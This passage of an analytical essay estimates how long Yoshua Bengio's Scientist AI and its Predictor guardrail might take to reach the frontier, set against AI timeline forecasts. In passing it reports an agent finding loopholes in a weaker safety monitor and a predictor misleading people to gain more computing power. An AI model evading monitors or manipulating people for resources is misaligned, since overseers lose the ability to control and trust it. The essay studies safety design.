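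Cunningham and colleagues report the same group's estimates that training methods became about 1.5 times as efficient each year at small scale and 2.5 times as efficient at frontier scale. Over five years, these rates compound to gains of about 8 times at small scale and 98 times at frontier scale. A university group testing small models could therefore conclude that a new method was a modest improvement when its advantage at frontier scale was more than ten times larger.

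In an appendix, they give an extreme version in which capability C depends on the quality of the methods A and the computing power T as

C = min(A, T) × T

If A is 100 and T is 10, C is 100. Improving the methods tenfold, to an A of 1,000, leaves C at 100 because there is too little computing power to use them. Raising T to 100 instead increases C to 10,000. Under these assumptions, even a perfect new idea would show no benefit until someone tested it at scale. They do not claim that AI works exactly this way. They also suggest that researchers may have found methods suited to large scale because companies kept scaling up, and might have found others if computing power had been fixed.

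This makes a long wait more likely for alternative paradigms, because their supporters cannot afford the test that could prove a method's worth. Frontier companies can afford it, but they have other uses for the money. According to an estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite, OpenAI used about 90% of its research computing in 2024 for experiments and only 10% for final training runs, so a large test of an outside idea would compete with the company's own experiments.

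Scaling up a method can also expose a weakness, as it did for support vector machines and capsule networks. Nobody can properly judge Scientist AI, therefore, until it has produced results on large models.

### Money and attention

Before 2012, neural networks were held back because most of the field worked on other methods. Today the neglected methods are those outside large language models. Staff numbers at frontier companies have grown two to three times a year, and the world's supply of AI chips doubles about every seven months, but most of those people and chips go to large language models. The writer who debated Byrnes cited Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, who has said that funding for fundamental AI research is hard to get. The writer suggested that someone who has already published the key idea might now be working on a drive-through chatbot.

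Alexander agrees that companies will not risk money on new paradigms while language models keep improving with scale, but he expects them to change quickly if the improvement stops. After a few months of confusion, they would try existing proposals until one worked, and progress would continue from where it had stopped. On this view, the wait depends more on when language models stop improving than on how good the alternatives are.

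OpenAI's o1 is better evidence that leading companies can add a method than that they can replace one. OpenAI kept its language models and added more reinforcement learning, which it already understood. One participant in the online debate *Do confident short timelines make sense?* took o1 as evidence that the leading companies can change course when a method stops producing gains. But no frontier company has yet abandoned language models for something else, so nobody knows how long such a change would take. Alexander's estimate of a few months seems optimistic for a company whose chips, staff and products all depend on the old approach. It also assumes that someone has kept developing the alternatives in the meantime, as a few small groups did for neural networks before 2012.

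### Whether new paradigms start weak

Byrnes goes further than the claim about seven years. He thinks language models will never become fully general and that the next paradigm will resemble the learning algorithm of the human brain. He expects it to arrive in 5 to 25 years. In *interview with steven byrnes on his mainline takeoff*, which the interviewer arranged after being surprised by how capable Claude Code had become, he still expected a qualitatively different kind of AI. He expects very little warning when it arrives, because going from a system that does anything impressive to one that outthinks people in almost every field might need no more than 30 person-years of work and take zero to two years.

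He reasons from the human brain, a single design that lets people learn to run companies and fly aircraft, and that must be simple enough for a fairly small set of genes to describe. He argues that language models get most of their ability from imitating text, so they quickly reach the level of their sources, while a brain-like system would have to work everything out for itself. It would look useless for a long time, but could surpass people soon after matching them. He compares it with AlphaZero, which started with no human games and became far better than any human player. He also expects a brain-like system to need about a thousandth of the computation used to train GPT-4, little enough for a single gaming graphics card.

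Ryan Greenblatt, another AI safety researcher, replied that a weaker version of any paradigm comes first. He argued that researchers will find an inefficient form of the brain's method and run it on a large cluster long before anyone can run an efficient form on a home computer. They will also combine it with language models or train it partly by imitation, because that gives useful results sooner. Greenblatt noted that a simple idea can still take years to develop. A 30-page guide could explain the core of a modern language model, yet researchers needed many years to work it out.

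He also disputed the lesson of AlphaZero. Game programs took many years to go from good amateur to champion level. Even within AlphaZero's approach, he estimated that ten times more computation improved play by two to four standard deviations of human skill. At that rate, going from a skilled player (two standard deviations above the median) to a strongly superhuman one (7.5 above) would take about 30 to 300 times more computation. That increase is much smaller than the one over a language model's whole development, but the progress would still be visible. He expects a smaller gain per tenfold increase when AI systems match top human experts.

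Another commenter added that evolution improves brains in small steps, so each part must have been useful on its own. Someone else replied that engineers developed the steam engine through a series of cruder machines that worked, but a person who copies a finished engine piece by piece may see nothing move until the last piece is in place. Byrnes accepted that early versions would exist and work badly, but he claims they would not impress anyone until the work was nearly done. He also thinks that adding imitation would hold a brain-like system back.

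The past cases fit Greenblatt's view better. Diffusion models, reinforcement learning and neural networks all spent years producing weak or narrow systems before they reached the frontier. But none of them was close to human-level general ability, so they aren't evidence about what happens at the point that worries Byrnes. Scientist AI would also learn largely from text that people wrote, and could start from an existing language model, so it is closer to Greenblatt's mixed systems than to a brain that learns from scratch.

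The switch from LSTMs to Transformers is the closest precedent within language modelling. In a related debate, one participant argued that the best published scores for predicting text hardly jumped when Transformers arrived, and improved at most somewhat faster afterwards. That participant guessed that the next new architecture would improve 1.5 to 2 times as fast as the old one. At that rate, a challenger starting at GPT-4's level would catch up with a frontier gaining 15 points a year in 2.7 to 5.5 years.

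## How long Scientist AI could take

In April 2026 Bengio said that building Scientist AI is "not something that's going to take a decade". By then the design was much closer to ordinary language models than the 2025 outline had been. The time earlier paradigms took to reach the frontier supports his claim for some versions of the project but not for others. A guardrail made by fine-tuning, a model trained from scratch and a faithful Bayesian system have very different precedents, so each needs its own estimate.

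### The 2026 design

Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, describe a neural network that they call the Predictor. It takes a statement y and some background x, both in ordinary language, and returns a probability that y is true. Training pushes this estimate towards the posterior

Pₙ(y | x) = P₀(y | x, Dₙ)

where P₀ is the prior and Dₙ is a fixed dataset of n statements. Developers can use any standard network and ordinary gradient descent. Bengio told 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation with a podcast, that only the training objective and the preparation of the data differ from current practice. Most of the improvements that companies make to language models should therefore carry over.

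The preparation step, contextualization, separates claims from facts, following the 2025 outline. Most text becomes a "communication act", a record that someone said something. A much smaller set is entered as plain fact, including computer-checked proofs, program outputs and scientific measurements. The factual form is also used for hypotheses whose truth nobody has observed.

When the data contain a claim, the Predictor has to estimate whether it is true as part of explaining why someone made it. Suppose an advert says that a used car has never crashed. If 70% of similar cars have never crashed, and sellers write this sentence 90% of the time when it is true and 60% of the time when it is false, the probability that the claim is true is 0.63 / (0.63 + 0.18), or 78%. The advert is weak evidence because many sellers would write the sentence even if the car had crashed. An ordinary language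 model mainly learns that adverts contain such sentences.

For harder questions, a second component called the Explainer proposes intermediate statements, much as a language model writes out its reasoning. The Predictor assigns each statement a probability and averages over them, so a user can inspect the steps behind an answer.

Training must reward the Predictor only for explaining the fixed dataset, not for what happens after people act on its predictions. Bengio and colleagues call this consequence-invariance. A system rewarded for its future accuracy could increase its reward by making the world easier to predict, for instance by misleading people into giving it more computing power. The rule excludes reinforcement learning that rewards outcomes in the world, which Bengio regards as a main source of unwanted goals.

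Ordinary program code around the Predictor decides what to release. Before releasing an answer, it asks the same Predictor how much the release would raise the risk of some harm H:

Δ = logit Q(H | release) − logit Q(H | withhold)

Here Q is the Predictor's estimate and logit p is ln(p / (1 − p)). If the risk is 1% with the answer and 0.1% without it, Δ is about 2.3, and a system with a threshold of 1 withholds the answer. Fifty releases that each add only 0.1 to the logit would together raise a risk of 0.1% to about 13% if their effects simply accumulate. Bengio and colleagues say that designers must check the combined risk separately.

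### What the safety proof covers

The main theorem limits the chance that training produces a dangerous Predictor, meaning one that would push the risk of H above a chosen limit even with the guardrail in place:

P(dangerous) ≤ C × R

R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors among randomly initialised networks with about the same loss. C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. If one network in a billion is dangerous and training multiplies the share by at most 1,000, the chance that training produces a dangerous Predictor is at most one in a million. If training can multiply the share by a billion, the theorem gives no useful bound.

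Bengio and colleagues expect R to be tiny because serious harm would need many coordinated mistakes. Purely as an illustration, they describe a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot that fails 100 users on 100 critical turns each. If each mistake occurred in 1% of networks, independently of the others, the share of networks making all 10,000 would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. If a single misjudgement caused all 10,000, the share would be 1%, so the conclusion depends almost entirely on how closely the mistakes are related.

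They expect C to be small because consequence-invariant training gives no signal that favours dangerous networks over safe ones. But they acknowledge that nobody can compute C or R directly. Testers could refute a claim that R is small by finding many dangerous networks, but failing to find any would not prove the claim.

The theorem does not cover fine-tuning, because R describes networks with random starting weights. A language model that has learned to imitate people may contain the coordinated patterns that a random network almost certainly lacks. Bengio accepts that a fine-tuned model would lack the guarantee, but he thinks it would probably be safe enough to be useful.

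### Plans and money

Bengio's non-profit, LawZero, plans to release the contextualization software first and then build a guardrail by fine-tuning a model whose weights anyone can download. It also wants to train small models, with fewer than 10 billion weights, from scratch and compare them with ordinary models of the same size trained on the same data. Bengio hopes these results will persuade companies or governments to pay for a full-scale model, which he thinks would cost billions of dollars. He said the final stage, an agent with similar safety guarantees, "might take more years than months".

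When he gave the interview, LawZero had raised about US$35 million from philanthropy. In September 2026, LawZero (2026) announced a commitment of up to C$300 million (a little over US$200 million) from Canada and Germany. The announcement includes statements of support from the responsible ministers in both governments. The ministers had signed a declaration on AI cooperation in February, according to the Government of Canada's *Canada and Germany sign AI joint declaration and launch Sovereign Technology Alliance* (2026). TVN24's *Wspólny projekt Kanady i Niemiec. Pomaga jeden z ojców chrzestnych AI* puts Canada's share at C$150 million and Germany's at €100 million (more than C$160 million). Those shares add up to slightly more than the announced maximum, perhaps because of rounding, and LawZero could receive less than the maximum.

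The money will pay for more researchers, an office in Berlin and computing facilities in Canada. It should cover the small experiments, and Bengio thinks a few hundred million dollars is enough for a proof of concept. The funding is about a tenth of the cost of even a two-billion-dollar training run.

### The clock has not started

LawZero does not appear to have published a trained Predictor. Its research page describes a non-technical overview of Scientist AI, the 2025 outline, and an experiment on whether language models notice noise added to their internal signals. The 2026 safety paper sets out what contextualization must achieve but gives no completed algorithm for it.

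Bengio said that most of the open-weight models the team has experimented with lost benchmark points after a little fine-tuning on any data, probably because their developers had trained them too closely on the tests. This makes it harder to show that the new objective preserves a model's abilities, since scores would fall anyway.

With no working demonstration yet, each estimate has to include the time until the first one as well as the wait that follows it.

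### A guardrail made by fine-tuning

The closest precedent is reinforcement learning added to language models, which took three years.

In April 2026, Bengio said a small guardrail "could happen quickly" and described the next year or two as a period of heavy engineering. Since research projects usually overrun, a first demonstration could come between April 2027 and October 2028.

AI tools could shorten the wait that follows. If half the work is engineering and the tools make that half four times as fast, as Anthropic's staff estimated for their own work, three years would shrink to about two. But a lack of prior research could lengthen the wait. Reinforcement learning had 27 years of research behind it when researchers applied it to GPT-2, while Bengio's objective has almost none. Diffusion took six years to go from a new objective to a leading method, so six years is a reasonable upper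 end.

The two stages together would take 2.5 to 8 years, so Scientist AI would reach the frontier between 2029 and 2034 if the method works. The Kaplan–Meier estimate for the six older paradigms gives a one-third chance of not having reached the frontier after 26 years, so it is sensible to allow a one-in-three chance that Scientist AI fails too.

It is also hard to define when Scientist AI would have caught up, because a guardrail can be useful without being the most accurate monitor. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Bengio, said that Anthropic had chosen its Mythos model to monitor Mythos because weaker models did the job less well. He added that a less intelligent guardrail could still be valuable as an independent judge, because it would be less likely to share the agent's motives. A company might adopt one for that reason before it led any benchmark.

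### How capable the guardrail must be

Bengio has softened his view of this requirement. When he launched LawZero in June 2025, he told the Guardian that a guardrail had to be at least as smart as the agent it monitored. In April 2026 he said the guardrail would need less computing power than the agent because it specialises in predicting harm.

He still has the earlier concern. In the same interview he warned that an agent could find loopholes in a monitor less capable than itself, and he called the fully adversarial case "hopeless" because no guardrail is perfect. In the long term, he proposes to train the agent and the guardrail as a single network, so that developers can keep the agent away from situations where the guardrail is unsure. This agentic version is the most distant part of the plan.

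The range of 2029 to 2034 fits the 2026 standard. Under the 2025 standard, developers would have to build a new guardrail for every generation of frontier models. LawZero could not do this with open-weight models, because they usually trail the strongest ones. A frontier company could do it by fine-tuning its own latest model, but Wiblin estimated that a monitor as capable as the agent would roughly double computing costs, and Bengio agreed. The wait would then depend more on whether companies wanted to pay for it than on the technique.

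### A model trained from scratch

Diffusion, which took six years to reach the frontier, is the closest precedent for training a full model with the new objective, because it also changed little except what the network learned to predict.

The first demonstration would probably take longer than the guardrail's because LawZero has to convert a whole training dataset into communication acts and facts. These datasets are large even for small models. For example, the 8-billion-parameter iLLaDA trained on 12 trillion tokens. One to three years seems a reasonable estimate.

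The same engineering speed-up would shorten diffusion's six years to about four. But Scientist AI would also have to catch up with language models, which keep improving. Suppose that after six years the method matched ordinary models of the same size, but its best system was as far behind the frontier as GPT-4 is today. If it then gained 20 points a year on Epoch AI's index, catching up would take another eight years. Reaching the frontier could therefore take 14 years from the first demonstration.

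| Step | Guardrail by fine-tuning | Trained from scratch |
|---|---|---|
| Years to a first demonstration | 0.5 to 2 | 1 to 3 |
| Wait in the closest past case | 3 | 6 |
| Wait if AI tools speed up the engineering | 2 | 4 |
| Wait if the method is slow to mature | 6 | 14 |
| Total from October 2026 | 2.5 to 8 | 5 to 17 |
| Arrival, if it works | 2029 to 2034 | 2031 to 2043 |

Bengio's "not a decade" falls inside both ranges, but in the second column it requires a fast start and billions of dollars from someone other than LawZero soon after the small experiments. He said that lack of attention is a bigger obstacle than lack of money, and that companies competing week by week find it hard to spare people for a different approach.

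### Faithful Bayesian inference at frontier scale

A faithful Scientist AI would calculate the posterior closely enough that users could rely on its probabilities for any important question. Its precedents are Bayesian neural networks and Gaussian processes, which have not reached the frontier after 34 and 30 years respectively. There is therefore no completed wait to base a forecast on, but the combined 64 years still limit how optimistic a forecast can be.

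If a paradigm had a 5% chance of reaching the frontier in any given year, 64 years without success would happen only about 4% of the time. The yearly chance is therefore probably below 5%, and the chance over the next ten years below 40%. A middle estimate of one success per 64 years gives about a 15% chance over ten years. These figures treat the two paradigms as independent evidence, but the two are closely related, so the true upper limits are higher.

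Computing requirements also suggest a long wait. Izmailov and colleagues needed about 61 million passes through the training data to sample the posterior of a small image network, whereas developers of language models typically go through most of their text about once. If a language model needed the same number of passes, and computing power kept growing 4.5-fold a year, a company would be able to do this for a model as large as today's in about 12 years, or 2038. The frontier would have advanced by then. Some approximations need less computation, but nobody has documented one at anything near frontier scale.

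A sensible range therefore runs from about 12 years to never. How much this matters depends on how closely Scientist AI has to match the posterior. The safety theorem does not require an exact match, and Bengio and colleagues propose handling errors by leaving wide margins and declining to answer when the Predictor is unsure. But their accuracy claims hold only in the limit of unlimited data and computation. Their fallback safety argument, for readers who doubt that C is small, depends on those claims and on the assumption that the ideal guardrail would be safe.

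Even an accurate posterior might perform poorly, as the one Izmailov and colleagues sampled did on corrupted images. But theirs was a posterior over network weights, and Bengio wants one over explanations of the world. He expects causal explanations to hold up better when conditions change, because physical laws stay the same even when the data look different.

### Whether diffusion is the right comparison

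The estimate for a model trained from scratch depends more than the others on the choice of reference class. Bengio's strongest argument for a short wait is that Scientist AI would change little about current methods. He also describes its training as closer to ordinary pretraining than to reinforcement learning, and pretraining already works well at scale.

But the new objective is harder to train on than diffusion's. A diffusion program adds the noise itself, so every training example has a known correct answer. Scientist AI has no such answer for most statements about people, politics or history, where the data contain only what someone said. It has to infer the truth from how well each hypothesis explains the claims and fits with everything else. Bengio and colleagues assume that the network will favor true explanations because they are compact and account for many claims at once. They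 also assume that it will apply the factual form correctly in subjects where it has rarely seen confirmed facts. They say experiments must check both assumptions, and neither has passed such a test at scale.

Bengio says that when this goes wrong, the Predictor will return an uncertain probability instead of a confident falsehood. That failure would be safe, but a guardrail that was unsure about every human situation would block too much to be useful. The Predictor might also encode beliefs that it cannot express in words. The safety paper acknowledges that its design only partly solves this problem, which alignment researchers call eliciting latent knowledge.

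Another objection is that systems that only predict may be less capable than systems that learn by acting. Wiblin recalled that language models a year or two earlier were very knowledgeable but struggled to use a web page until they got a lot of extra training. Bengio answered that Scientist AI could learn from records of what any agent did and what followed. This is plausible, but iLLaDA's developers attributed its ten-point deficit to the lack of reinforcement learning, a method Scientist AI would deliberately avoid.

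Wiblin also doubted Bengio's claim that the method could be more capable than current ones, because if it could, companies would already be investing in it. Bengio replied that he had not yet published the mathematics and that companies were preoccupied with small improvements to their existing approach. He has since published the mathematics, so if companies still don't invest, that would be stronger evidence against his claim than it was before.

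If diffusion does not seem like a close match, all nine paradigms in the table can be used instead. The Kaplan–Meier estimate for these is that about 26% reach the frontier within 14 years of a first demonstration. Allowing a one-in-three chance of failure, as for the guardrail, gives 67%. The probability that a model trained from scratch reaches the frontier by 2043 is somewhere between these figures, and the lack of ground truth for most training statements is a reason to put it below the midpoint.

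### Forecasts for agentic AI

These ranges matter mainly relative to when AI agents become too capable to control. Nobody forecasts that date directly, so the comparison has to rely on forecasts of general AI and automated research.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) sets a target of March 2028 for an automated AI researcher. On Metaculus, a public forecasting website, the July 2026 estimates were August 2028 for "weakly general" AI and October 2032 for the first general AI system. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), the Forecasting Research Institute reported median forecasts for general AI of 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters, people with strong records in earlier forecasting contests. Those dates assume that general AI arrives before 2100, and they define it as AI that is better than nine in ten professionals at every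 mainly non-physical occupation. The institute has said that the median expert seems to be substantially underestimating progress.

*Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, by Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead of the AI Futures Project, estimated that the length of task AI can complete doubles every 4 to 4.5 months. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, estimated that length at 16 hours or more for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview. At that rate, AI would be able to complete tasks that take a working year of 2,000 hours after seven more doublings, in the second half of 2028. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable, so this extrapolation has a weak starting point.

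| Event | Date |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's target for an automated AI researcher | March 2028 |
| AI completes year-long tasks, if the trend holds | Late 2028 |
| Metaculus, first general AI system | October 2032 |
| Superforecasters, general AI | 2047 |
| Experts, general AI | 2050 |
| Fine-tuned guardrail | 2029 to 2034 |
| Scientist AI trained from scratch | 2031 to 2043 |
| Faithful Bayesian inference at frontier scale | 2038 to never |

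Both of the nearer versions of Scientist AI would arrive in time under the slow forecasts, if they work, but even the guardrail would be late under the fast ones. A company's target is weak evidence of when it will succeed, for the same reasons that Bengio's estimate is. But OpenAI said in *Path to Astra* (September 2026) that GPT-6 Astra had already become its first model to reach the Critical level for cybersecurity, the top level in its safety framework. It had first treated a model as High, the level below, in February.

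A Critical rating describes what a model could do and does not mean that people have lost control of it. OpenAI responded by limiting access to the model's full capabilities. The rating does mean that a guardrail that could reliably judge whether an agent's next action was an attack would already be useful in 2026, before the development period for one has begun.

### What a slowdown of one or two years would change

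A slowdown at the frontier would give the alternatives more time, but how much it helped would depend on when dangerous agents would otherwise arrive. The table gives a rough estimate of the chance that each version arrives in time. It assumes that every date within each range is equally likely and keeps the one-in-three chance of failure.

| Version and deadline | No slowdown | One year | Two years |
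|---|---|---|---|
| Guardrail, March 2028 | 0% | 0% | 11% |
| Guardrail, October 2032 | 42% | 55% | 67% |
| From scratch, March 2028 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| From scratch, October 2032 | 6% | 11% | 17% |

The zeros mean only that the deadline falls before the range begins. A delay of one or two years would help the guardrail most if general AI would otherwise arrive in the early 2030s, but it would help no version much if general AI would otherwise arrive in 2028.

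A slowdown in frontier models would also help the model trained from scratch, which the table leaves out. If frontier models stopped improving for two years while the challenger kept gaining 20 points a year, the challenger would close a 41-point gap in about two years instead of eight. That would bring the slow end of the range forward from 2043 to about 2037, but only if the slowdown exempted the challenger. A general limit on large training runs would also stop a full-scale Scientist AI, though it would not affect LawZero's small models and fine-tuning experiments.

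Bengio hopes that the guardrail will give researchers more time to work on the stronger designs. Companies could add an early version to their existing monitors, which would reduce some risks in the meantime. He calls this an "anytime answer", a plan that offers some protection whenever time runs out. A pause would help this plan most if it began after LawZero had a working demonstration, because companies would then have something to test during the pause.
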